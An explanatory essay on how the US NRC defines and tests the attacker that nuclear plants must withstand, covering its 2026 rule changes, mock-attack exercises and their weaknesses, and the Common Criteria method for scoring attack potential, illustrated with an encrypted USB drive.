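These reasons are better grounds for rejecting a demand that guards shoot down airliners than for rejecting a demand for shields. A steel barrier doesn't depend on which weapons civilians may own, and plants already build barriers against truck bombs. To reject the shields, the NRC could not rely on the limit on what private guards can reasonably face. It needed to show that airline security and damage control were enough without the shields, or that the shields would not work well enough to justify a requirement.

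Several commenters also objected to the procedure, saying that the NRC had postponed its decision on air attack until the final rule, so the public could not comment on its real position. The NRC replied that it had listed all twelve factors in the proposed rule, asked how to address them, and stayed open to changing its mind.

The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the court upheld it. An American court reviewing a regulation generally asks whether the agency considered what Congress told it to and explained its decision rationally. The court doesn't decide for itself which attackers a plant must defeat. The 2005 act gave challengers a weak legal basis because it required the NRC only to consider threats from the air. The ruling therefore established that the NRC was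 legally entitled to leave aircraft out, but not whether a plant would survive a crash.

### The Energy Department's stronger attacker

The Department of Energy (DOE) writes its own DBTs for the government's nuclear sites. NRC staff described a long-standing commitment to comparable protection at comparable facilities, but GAO found that the NRC's requirements against sabotage were generally less rigorous than DOE's.

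The two agencies had used similar intelligence to choose the number of attackers, and their analyses of past vehicle bombs were also similar. But DOE's DBT included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not, including some weapons that NRC staff had considered and dropped. GAO noted that adding these weapons would have forced power plants to take substantial further measures. Since the agencies had similar intelligence, at least about numbers and bombs, they probably differed more over what to demand of the defenders than over what they believed about terrorists.

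DOE set a still more demanding DBT for sites that store nuclear weapons or material that could be used in one. Its officials said that the theft or detonation of a weapon would have consequences orders of magnitude worse than sabotage at a reactor. NRC officials rejected any comparison between this DBT and the one for power plants. They seem right about this, because a thief also has to get out with the material and so needs a stronger team than a saboteur does.

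This reply doesn't cover the commercial fuel plants that hold weapons-usable material. The NRC sets a stricter DBT for them than for power plants, but the fairer comparison is with a DOE site that holds the same material. A bomb made from stolen uranium would do the same damage whichever agency had regulated the site. Both agencies say they match protection to consequences, which is a reason to make both kinds of site plan for the same attacker. But the NRC also limits the DBT to what a private force can reasonably face, so the DBT depends on the guards as well as the material. If DOE expects more of its guards than the NRC expects of a company's, the same material could be less well protected at the company's plant.

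### Who gets to see the threat

Secrecy made all these disputes harder to resolve. GAO observed that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted that plants were secure. GAO had to put some of its own findings in a classified version of the audit.

The secrecy also gave the industry a better chance than the public to influence the DBT. Because the NRC had shown NEI the draft, NEI could object in 2003 to particular weapons and a particular bomb size, with cost estimates for each site. Members of the public who commented on the proposed rule in 2005 and 2006 did not know which weapons the NRC had dropped, so they could not argue that it had dropped the wrong one.

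Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a company cannot prepare for an attacker it is not allowed to know about. The NRC said it had tried to word the rule so that the public would know the types of attack that plants must withstand, without compromising the plants' security. Audits like the GAO's may be a partial remedy. Its auditors, who had clearance, compared the draft with the final version and reported publicly that weapons had been removed, at which stage, and what reasons officials gave, without naming any of the weapons.

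### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The agency's proposed rule, published in June 2026, keeps the design basis threat in section 73.1 as the attacker that reactor security must address (NRC, 2026). Most of the important changes concern what a plant must do in response.

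Plants must currently provide "high assurance" of protection, which the new text would change to "reasonable assurance". The NRC considers this only a change in wording, because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

The change to the objective is more substantial. Plants currently must protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent any release of radiation above dose limits that the NRC already uses in licensing. The agency argues that some new reactor designs have no conventional core, so an objective based on core damage may not fit them. Existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

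The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear plant security, considers this one of the most significant changes. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that cause severe damage and a larger radioactive release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. That warning is compatible with the NRC's account. A plant that prevents core damage would comply, but under the proposal's wording, so would one that let attackers damage the core, as long as the release stayed below the limits.

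An operator that chose the new objective would also have to look for "achievable target sets", which are combinations of equipment that the attackers in the DBT could destroy or disable, leaving the plant unable to act in time to prevent a release above the limits. If a small reactor would cool itself safely even after attackers wrecked every pump, and nothing else at the site could lead to an excessive release, the operator would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. If safety depended on a worker opening a valve, the operator would have to make sure that the worker could do so during an attack. Two plants could therefore have very different duties even if they faced the same DBT.

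The proposal would also remove the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant and let each operator work out how many it needs. A plant could rely partly on local police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, objects that police have competing priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

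If police replaced a plant's private guards, a DBT limit based on what a private force can reasonably face would no longer fit the plant's defenders. Police might bring more people and, in some places, heavier weapons, but they would need time to reach the plant.

Operators that keep spent fuel in dry casks outside an operating reactor's protected area could choose lighter rules that no longer require them to protect against the DBT. The NRC reasons that a saboteur could achieve far less against robust casks with no fuelled reactor beside them.

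The idea of a reasonable defence also appears in smaller changes. The NRC does not claim that attackers have lost interest in disease-causing agents, but it would drop them from its definition of contraband because identifying them is beyond the reasonable capabilities of a plant's security program.

The proposal would also relax the rules for handling restricted security information, without making it public. Staff could view the information on networked computers with suitable controls, and discuss it over commercial encrypted voice systems without separate NRC approval of the technology. The NRC says the current restrictions do not match the DBT's focus on attackers who do not work for a state. But its 1967 exclusion was about foreign governments attacking plants. Governments also steal information, and a thief working for one could pass it to someone else.

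The proposal is stricter about moderately sensitive nuclear material. The current rules for this material date from 1979, and studies after September 11 found risks that they did not address. Under the proposal, operators would have to detect a theft promptly, delay it and prepare for conditions at their own site. Some new reactors will use fuel in this category, called high-assay low-enriched uranium. UCS welcomes the stricter rules because it considers this fuel potentially useful to terrorists who want to build a nuclear weapon.

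The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing and staff fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh argued in a press release that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security. Lyman replied that the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. He also criticised the recent elimination of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which in 2006 housed the threat assessment staff whose independence GAO wanted to protect.

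The NRC justifies its proposal much more by flexibility and new technology than by any change in what terrorists can do. The proposal could still be right, because a reactor that cannot release much radiation needs less protection from the same attackers. The case is weaker for existing plants, whose physical weaknesses have not changed. For these plants, the NRC cites mature training programs and better detection technology. It asked commenters whether new reactors without a comparable record should get the same relief, including fewer drills.

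The rule is not yet final. Comments closed on July 27, 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed November 23 as the date for the final rule. By September 1, the date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If the NRC keeps to that date and to the intervals in its proposal, the rule will take effect in February 2027 and plants will have to comply by July.

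## Testing a site against its design basis threat

Once a plant has a security plan, the NRC needs evidence that the plan would defeat the attacker described in the DBT. Analysts can estimate on paper whether it would. The NRC also stages mock attacks, which still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in the plans.

### The calculation on paper

GAO lists three elements of an effective defence for a fixed site: detecting an attack early, delaying the attackers, and responding with enough force. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, use a short formula that combines them:

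P_E = P_I × P_N

P_E, the effectiveness of the security system, is the probability that it defeats a given attack. P_I is the probability that the guards interrupt the attackers, or reach them before they finish. P_N is the probability that guards who interrupt the attackers then defeat them.

To find P_I, an analyst follows one path from the edge of the site to the target. At each point where a sensor or a person might notice the attackers, the analyst estimates the chance of detection and the time the attackers would still need to finish. An alarm is useful only if that time is longer than the guards need to respond. The critical detection point is the last point on the path where this is true.

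Suppose saboteurs are heading for a vital pump, and after an alarm the guards need four minutes (an invented figure) to intercept them.

| Point on the path | Chance of detection | Time the attackers still need | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence | 70% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Outer door of the pump building | 60% | 4.5 minutes | Yes |
| Inner door | 90% | 2 minutes | No |
| The pump | 99% | 30 seconds | No |

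The chance that the sensors on the fence and the outer door both miss the attackers is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the probability of interruption, P_I, is 0.88. If the guards win 80% of the fights they reach in time, the system's overall effectiveness, P_E, is 0.88 × 0.8, or about 70%.

The two inner points have the best sensors on the path but add nothing to this result, because if the first alarm came from the inner door, the guards would arrive after the pump was wrecked. Counting these points would raise P_I above 99.9%. The guards would almost certainly learn of the attack, but that figure would include cases where they learned too late to stop it.

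For the same reason, a perfect sensor at the inner door would leave P_E at 70%. A steel barrier just behind that door would raise P_E to about 79% if it took two and a half minutes to breach. The attackers would then still need four and a half minutes after the inner alarm, so the existing sensor would contribute to P_E. The same barrier outside the perimeter fence would be useless, because the attackers could cut through it before anyone knew they were there. One plant that GAO visited improved its odds by adding a second intrusion detection system in its outer grounds, which the NRC did not require, so that its guards would get their first alarm sooner.

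For theft, the attackers' time runs until they leave with the material, so a later alarm can still be useful.

Nearly every number in the calculation depends on the DBT. Attackers with explosives get through a door faster than attackers with crowbars, an insider might switch off a sensor, and a larger team is harder to beat. Analysts must also repeat the calculation for other paths and judge the site by the worst one, since a competent attacker would look for it. The multiplication assumes the sensors fail independently. If one power cut could disable the sensors on both the fence and the outer door, 88% would be too high.

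### How a mock attack works

P_N is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it depends on what people do in a gunfight. A force-on-force exercise tests it more directly by sending a trained team to attack the plant while its guards try to stop them. The NRC has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

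Inspectors start with a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would cause a release of radiation. They tour the site, read its security plan and work through possible attacks in tabletop exercises before choosing a scenario. The mock attackers turn the scenario into a detailed mission and rehearse it. According to the NRC, the plant has about two weeks to object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the DBT.

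During the exercise, a second set of guards handles the plant's actual security. The participants carry weapons that fire blanks and use laser equipment to simulate live fire, and controllers follow each of them.

The mock attackers cannot exceed the DBT's limits on numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics. When GAO reported in 2006, an inspection typically included three exercises over three days. The commissioners had recently agreed to let a plant that clearly won the first two volunteer to face attackers stronger than the DBT in the third. This would have shown something about the plant's margin, but only plants that did well could volunteer, so the NRC would have learned least about the plants whose margin was probably thinnest.

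Until 2026 the NRC gave each exercise one of three labels. An exercise was "effective" if the guards protected the target set, "ineffective" if the attackers destroyed or disabled everything in it, and "indeterminate" if an anomaly made the result unreliable. A plant could therefore lose most of the equipment in a target set without failing. That makes sense physically, because the remaining equipment would be enough to prevent the release, but the label would not show how close the attackers had come to succeeding.

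### How often plants fail

The NRC does not publish the details of individual exercises. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that the agency had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. Of those 57, 27 (47%) failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests. He says about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year in the current program, which dates from 2004. Lyman is a critic of the industry, so the improvement he reports is fairly believable.

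The NRC's annual reports to Congress combine the exercises with other security inspections. *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) summarises the report for 2015. The agency carried out 242 inspections that year, 22 of which included mock attacks, and made 138 findings, all but two in the lowest categories of significance. If 22 inspections with mock attacks is typical for a year, Lyman's rate amounts to one or two failures a year.

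The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) explains that an ineffective exercise counted as a "Green" finding, the label for very low safety significance. If the same grading applied in 2015, the 136 minor findings could include one for a plant that lost its whole target set. The 138 findings therefore don't show that the guards nearly always won.

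Failure rates from different periods are also hard to compare, because the number of exercises per inspection has changed. Suppose a plant has a 95% chance of winning any one exercise, and one loss counts as failing the inspection. It would fail about 14% of inspections with three exercises, 10% with two and 5% with one. The NRC went from three exercises to two in about 2014, so part of any later fall in the failure rate could have come from running fewer exercises.

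At one plant that GAO observed, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. In two of the exercises they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. Once the guards in those two exercises had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT allowed, they left the outer positions that covered the hole the attackers had made in the perimeter.

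These guards were using the DBT as information about the enemy. A real attacker isn't bound by its limit, and one more person could have walked through the gap. Guards who know the limit will find it hard to forget, so they may learn to stop looking too soon if a test never exceeds it.

The NRC required the plant to add security equipment immediately and kept inspectors there until it was in place. The owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million over the next six months on measures including more guards inside the vital area, more cameras and higher firing positions. It also demolished several buildings that could have hidden attackers. The plant passed a second inspection, though a few guards wasted ammunition on attackers who were out of range. The laser equipment recorded this, whereas the older method had relied on participants to judge whether they had hit anyone.

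### Leaks and artificial conditions

GAO's auditors observed three inspections, and information about the planned attack leaked at two of them. Before each exercise, staff walk through the site to check that it is safe for the participants. On one of these walks, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At the other inspection, guards could watch the attackers take up their starting positions inside the protected area.

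A leak like this can change the result considerably. In the pump example, guards who knew the target could wait nearby and respond in under two minutes. The inner door's alarm would then come soon enough for them to interrupt the attack, and P_I would rise from 88% to nearly 99% with no improvement to the plant. The NRC responded by revising its procedures for the safety walks and telling inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew the plan. It was harder to address the large number of people who had seen each scenario, all of whom had signed nondisclosure forms.

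The timing was predictable too. Plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, and the day and night attacks followed the same schedule each time. The attackers usually started their attack soon after the agreed period began, though NRC officials told GAO that they sometimes waited longer to keep the guards uncertain.

Other problems made the results less informative without clearly favouring the guards. An exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so if a plant's outer defence was strong, its inner one might never be tested. NEI suggested letting the attackers continue through each layer, and NRC officials thought the idea worth considering. The controllers also varied in quality. One plant used volunteers from its own staff who had no security background, and the NRC concluded that their level of training had contributed to inconclusive exercises. NEI later wrote guidelines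 for controllers and ran a training workshop.

### Guards and attackers from one company

Before the September 11 attacks, plants often recruited mock attackers from their own guards, other plants' guards and state police, so the attackers' quality varied. The NRC and the industry replaced them after October 2004 with a standing team trained to NRC standards. Wackenhut, the company that managed the team, also guarded many of the plants the team would attack.

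A defeat for the guards could therefore embarrass the company that managed the attackers. The NRC acknowledged at the time that people might see a conflict of interest. G4S, which also guarded nuclear plants, later managed the mock attackers, and the NRC required a clear separation between that team and the plants' security forces. The agency also kept control of the exercises and brought in advisers from U.S. Special Operations Command to judge the attackers' performance independently.

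These measures make it harder for a team to lose on purpose, since a military adviser should notice if it hesitates at an open door. They don't remove the motive to lose, and outsiders cannot judge how well the measures work.

The industry still manages the attackers. According to the NRC's 2026 background paper, NEI administers one team, while Entergy and NextEra, two companies that own nuclear plants, administer the other. This conflict of interest is arguably no better than the earlier one, when the same company handled both guarding and attacking, since an owner may have to pay to fix any weakness the attackers find.

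### The intrusion at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, the oldest of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the outside wall of the building where the Department of Energy stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and struck it with a hammer before guards detained them.

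DOE assumes that the attacker at such a site is a team that could steal a nuclear weapon or the material for one. The probability of neutralizing three unarmed protesters once guards reached them (P_N) was close to 100%, so the failure lay in the probability of interrupting them in time (P_I). The department's inspector general found that sensors had raised alarms, but important cameras were out of service and guards were used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

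In the formula, an intruder counts as detected only once someone decides that the alarm is real. Suppose the guards in the pump example ignored half of all real alarms. The chance of detection would fall from 70% to 35% at the fence and from 60% to 30% at the outer door. P_I would then be 1 − (0.65 × 0.7), or about 55%, and P_E would drop from 70% to 44%. An attacker strong enough to cut the guards' chance of winning from 80% to 50% would also lower P_E from 70% to 44%.

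An exercise can easily miss this sort of weakness. Guards who know that a mock attack is due will take every alarm seriously that night, and the site has weeks to repair its cameras. The exercise therefore shows how the guards perform at their most alert. A surprise test would show more about an ordinary night, but the NRC gives notice partly for safety, because the guards carry live ammunition.

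The intrusion shows that a site prepared for strong attackers may still fail to stop weak ones. It is not evidence that a capable team would have got the uranium, because the activists never entered the building. A routine inspection is more likely than a mock attack to find a broken camera. GAO sampled 18 reports on the NRC's routine security inspections of power plants, and 12 of them listed a problem or something to correct, including a failed intrusion detection system.

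### The April 2026 vote

The NRC had been reducing its role in the exercises for more than a decade before 2026. It had already gone from leading three exercises to leading two. In May 2024, the commissioners approved a further cut, to one exercise led by the NRC and one run by the plant while inspectors watched. The change took effect on January 1, 2026, at the start of a new three-year cycle.

A month later the NRC's staff proposed going back to two NRC-led exercises, both in a single visit, and dropping the observed one. They reasoned that a single exercise might end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack, and that inspectors would have to return if bad weather or faulty equipment spoiled it. Under the proposal, the NRC would choose the target sets, directions of attack and DBT attributes, and a plant could use them to write the scenario, which the NRC would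 approve. The staff also wanted to drop the "effective" and "ineffective" labels.

In April the commissioners accepted the new role for plants and the end of the labels, but not the second exercise. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording the decision, the NRC will only observe one exercise run by the plant after the current cycle, a step the staff had not recommended.

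| | NRC-led exercises | Observed plant-run exercises | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from January 2026 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Staff proposal, February 2026 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Commission's decision, current cycle | 1 | 1 | No |
| Commission's decision, after the current cycle | 0 | 1 | No |

Plant-run tests are an old idea. Lyman recounts that the NRC cancelled its exercises in 1998 under industry pressure and reinstated them after staff leaked their objections to the press. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself while the NRC watched. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, dismissed this as a rubber stamp. By Lyman's account, the NRC was close to adopting the proposal when the September 11 attacks made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to evaluate each plant's security at least every three years, with force-on-force exercises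 that simulate the DBT as far as practicable. In July 2025, NEI asked the NRC to stop leading these exercises.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that plants know their buildings better than the NRC does, so their input will make the scenarios more realistic. He added that the NRC will still choose the target. He also expects that without labels both sides will focus on what they can learn instead of who won.

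The point about realism is reasonable, especially as the DBT includes attackers with inside help. But it supports the staff's proposal just as well, since the proposal would have used the plants' knowledge while leaving the NRC in charge. And knowing where a plant is weakest doesn't give its owner a reason to send the attackers there.

Efficiency is the other main argument. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes the new security inspections as needing about half the previous resources. Staff estimated that their proposals would cut a plant's annual inspection hours from 287 to between 149 and 170, with more than half of the saving coming from the exercises. But most of that saving did not depend on how many exercises the NRC led. By the staff's figures, leading one exercise per visit instead of two saves only about 32 hours every three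 years.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they violate the 2005 law. The law requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include exercises, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC could argue that watching a plant's exercise is part of conducting an evaluation. The conflict of interest is harder to answer, because none of the three safeguards that the NRC's staff list against it applies when the agency only observes a plant's own exercise. Those safeguards are an independent team of attackers, standardised laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios that the NRC writes. The commissioners have asked staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the first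 two.

Staff also announced two changes that did not need the commissioners' approval. A scoring system, developed by the industry and modelled on one at DOE, will limit how many of the DBT's attributes a single scenario can combine. Exercises will leave out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow, unattended openings, and other inspections will look for those weaknesses instead. The aim is to avoid contrived attacks, and a scenario that uses every attribute at once may well be contrived. But a plant could now pass without ever facing an attacker with all of the DBT's attributes, whereas in 2006 the NRC was offering its best plants a test harder than the DBT.

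Ending the labels may most affect what outsiders can know. An earlier NRC fact sheet already described the exercises as "not pass/fail inspections", but the agency still recorded which plants had failed. Staff say the annual report to Congress will need a new format because there will be no formal outcomes to include. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly, and to provide a plan for the transition by June 2028. Inspectors will still record individual weaknesses, but Congress and the public will have no failure rate to help them check whether performance has declined.

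## How Common Criteria scores an attack

A Common Criteria evaluation starts with a claim by the manufacturer, whereas an NRC mock attack starts with a fixed attacker and tests whether the guards can win. The manufacturer states in a document called the security target what the product protects and which of the five AVA_VAN levels it meets, and evaluators look for an attack that disproves the claim. A successful attack counts against the product only if its attack potential score is low enough.

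The current points come from the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria methodology, also published as ISO/IEC 18045. According to the security testing company atsec (2024), new evaluations have had to use this edition since July 2024, except for one type that can use the older version until the end of 2026. The standard's maintenance board has since published many corrections in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (CCMB, 2025). The corrections to the scoring annex fix cross-references and do not change the points.

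### Searching, testing and rating

Evaluators search for weaknesses more thoroughly at higher levels. At level 1, they check public sources for known problems. At level 2, they also look for new ones, guided mainly by their experience of similar products. At level 3, they concentrate on parts of the design documents that have raised concerns, and they read conference papers and university theses as well as the usual security bulletins. At levels 4 and 5, they write down a method in advance and apply it to all the design evidence. From level 2 upwards, the manufacturer must list any components from other companies, and CCMB's corrections require evaluators to look for published weaknesses in those components too.

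Evaluators can consider almost any method of attack, including bypassing a protection, tampering with it, guessing a secret, eavesdropping on the product, and exploiting instructions that lead users to set it up badly. One exception is a mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm. Evaluators check that the product implements the algorithm correctly, but AVA_VAN does not cover attempts to break the algorithm itself.

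Evaluators run tests where they need to confirm that an attack works. They do not always have to finish it. Suppose an experiment reveals part of a secret key. They can stop there if they can show how an attacker would realistically get the rest, but the score has to include the remaining work. It covers everything from finding the weakness to demonstrating the attack on the product, including building any test equipment. (Smartcard evaluators give separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it, as a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, shows.)

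Evaluators can skip the calculation when an attack is obviously too easy or too hard for the score to matter. In their final report, they still have to rate all five factors for every exploitable weakness and every residual vulnerability, which is a known weakness that attackers of the assumed strength could not exploit.

Evaluators don't have to look for attacks above the claimed level, so the list of residual vulnerabilities may be far from complete. However, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says they should search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass before the paperwork on their final report is complete, in case someone has published a new weakness in the meantime.

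### The five factors

The score is the sum of the points for five factors. The lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 57.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months, and 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
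| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

**Elapsed time** includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Evaluators estimate it for the worst case, which in the pass-number example meant assuming the user had picked only four digits. The first two weeks add very little to the score. The second, third and fourth months add three points each. The points stop rising after six months, so an attack that takes seven months scores the same as one that takes five years.

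**Expertise** is general skill with products of this type. A layman has no particular skill. A proficient attacker is familiar with how such products behave. An expert also understands the underlying hardware, protocols and algorithms, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. With an encrypted USB drive, for example, a layman could follow instructions from a website, and a proficient attacker might know that the drive erases itself after ten wrong passwords. An expert might work out how to stop the drive from counting wrong passwords.

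Adding more people with the same skills doesn't raise the score, so five proficient attackers still score 3. The rating for multiple experts applies only when separate steps of the attack need experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of chips.

The rating depends on the skill the attack requires, which can fall over time. If someone publishes a tool that automates the difficult part, a layman may be able to carry out an attack that used to need an expert.

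**Knowledge of the target** concerns facts about this particular product. Public information is anything an attacker could find online. Restricted information is what the manufacturer shares with other companies under a nondisclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams at the manufacturer, and critical information is known to only a few people there. Source code could therefore score 0 for an open-source product and 11 for a competing product if only a few people at its manufacturer can see the code.

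**Window of opportunity** is the amount of access to the product that the attack requires. It covers both the length of access and the number of copies, because some hardware attacks destroy the device and the attacker has to start again with another. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. The factor scores 0 if the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting enough copies.

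Window of opportunity differs from elapsed time because attackers can often do most of the work away from the target. Someone might spend three weeks preparing an attack at home and then need the victim's device for an hour. The three weeks count as elapsed time, but the window of opportunity is rated "easy".

A window of opportunity rated "none" has no point value because the attacker can never get enough access. If a system changes its key every week and an attack on the key takes two weeks, the weakness exists but nobody can use it. Regular patrols might protect a terminal in a guarded building in the same way, but they would not help a product that attackers can reach over a network.

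**Equipment** is standard if anyone can easily get it, like a free download or a simple attack script. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build. The methodology's examples are hundreds of networked PCs and tools that analyse a chip's power consumption, although an attacker today could rent the computing power. Bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is very expensive, or is available only to certain buyers. Equipment also counts as bespoke if different steps of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment.

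These points are a guide, so when an attack falls near a boundary, evaluators can choose a value in between, such as 2 or 3 for the window of opportunity if the attack uses up 20 copies. According to the methodology, nobody has proved the values mathematically, and they may need adjusting for a particular technology. Evaluators are supposed to ask the certification authority for guidance on this, and the authority can require a different method.

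### From points to levels

Five bands of scores determine which AVA_VAN levels a product can meet after a successful attack.

| Score of the successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

If an attack on a product scores in the Moderate band, an attacker with Moderate potential can defeat the product, so it resists only the band below, Enhanced-Basic. A product must resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential to meet level 3, Moderate potential to meet level 4, and High potential to meet level 5. No level requires a product to resist attacks that score 25 or more, so a product can hold the highest certificate even if such an attack on it is known.

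Levels 1 and 2 both require resistance to attackers with Basic potential, but evaluators search more thoroughly for weaknesses at level 2. A product that passes level 1 could therefore fail level 2, because the evaluators might find an easy attack that was missing from the public sources.

The pass-number example does not quite fit these tables. The methodology gives the guessing attack a total of 1 and places it below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0. The example also assumes easy access to the terminal, which would normally add a point. Neither discrepancy changes the result, which is a failure at every level.

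### An encrypted USB drive

Suppose a manufacturer claims level 3 for an encrypted USB drive that unlocks with a password. The evaluators find that an expert could recover the encryption key by measuring how much power the drive's chip uses. The expert would need a month to develop the attack, specialised measuring equipment, and a design document that the manufacturer shares only with its suppliers. After practising on a few drives from a shop, the expert would need a stolen drive for only a few hours.

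This attack scores 4 for the month, 6 for the expert, 3 for the restricted document, 1 for easy access and 4 for the equipment. The total is 18, in the Moderate band. The drive therefore resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential but not those with Moderate potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack, the drive meets level 3, as the manufacturer claimed, but it would have failed level 4.

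The evaluators then notice that a program on the computer checks the password and sends the drive an unlock command, which is the same for every drive and every password. A proficient attacker could use free software to record the command from a drive bought in a shop and send it to a stolen one. If we allow up to two weeks for this work, the two attacks compare as follows.

| Factor | Measuring the chip's power use | Replaying the unlock command |
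|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **6** |
| Attack potential needed | Moderate | Basic |

The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the result, because a thief who knew both attacks would have no reason to use the harder one. The drive therefore now fails every level, even though the average of the two scores, 12, would be enough for level 2.

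The manufacturer can use the same rule to decide what to repair. Shielding the chip might raise the power attack from 18 to 25 or more, but the drive would still fail because the unlock command would still work. If the manufacturer instead made the drive check the password itself, and this stopped the replay attack, the result would return to 18 without any change to the chip.

Under the methodology, the manufacturer uses the same points to choose which level to claim, based on the highest-scoring attack the drive must withstand. If the drive has to withstand an attack that scores 5 and another that scores 18, the manufacturer needs level 4 to cover the second. The level 3 claim made sense only if the manufacturer was willing to leave the drive vulnerable to the power attack.

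### Attacks with several steps

Many attacks combine weaknesses, and one weakness can make another easier to exploit, so evaluators have to consider combinations as well as rate each weakness separately. Suppose the drive had a fault that let anyone read the restricted design information from its memory. That information would become public, which would cut the power attack's score from 18 points to 15. If free software also replaced the specialised equipment, the score would fall to 11 and the drive would fail level 3, even though neither change is an attack by itself.

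Evaluators also have to avoid counting the same resources twice. For secure hardware, 2020 guidance in the Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of documents for Common Criteria evaluators, requires them to score the whole attack path once, from preparation to success, and forbids adding up separate scores for each step. Suppose the power attack had two steps that both needed the expert and the measuring equipment. Scoring the steps separately would count those 10 points twice and raise the total from 18 to at least 28. The drive would then seem to resist even High attack potential, although the attacker would still need only one expert and one set of equipment.

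### Trading time for skill

An attacker can partly substitute one factor for another, so the same attack often has several possible scores. The table compares four ways of carrying out the power attack, using invented times. Each total includes 3 points for the restricted document and 1 for easy access.

| Attacker | Time | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert (6) | One month (4) | Specialised (4) | 18 |
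| One proficient attacker (3) | Three months (10) | Specialised (4) | 21 |
| One expert (6) | One week (1) | Bespoke (7) | 18 |
| Experts in two fields (8) | Two weeks (2) | Specialised (4) | 18 |

Evaluators are supposed to use the combination with the lowest score, which here is 18. If they considered only the proficient attacker, they would score the attack at 21, in the High band, and the drive would wrongly pass level 4.

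"Least expensive" refers to points, not money. Equipment that costs a fortune might save an expert three weeks and leave the score at 18. A criminal gang might find this option far less attractive than a government would, but the total treats the two as equal. (Whether it makes sense to add such different things together is a separate question.)

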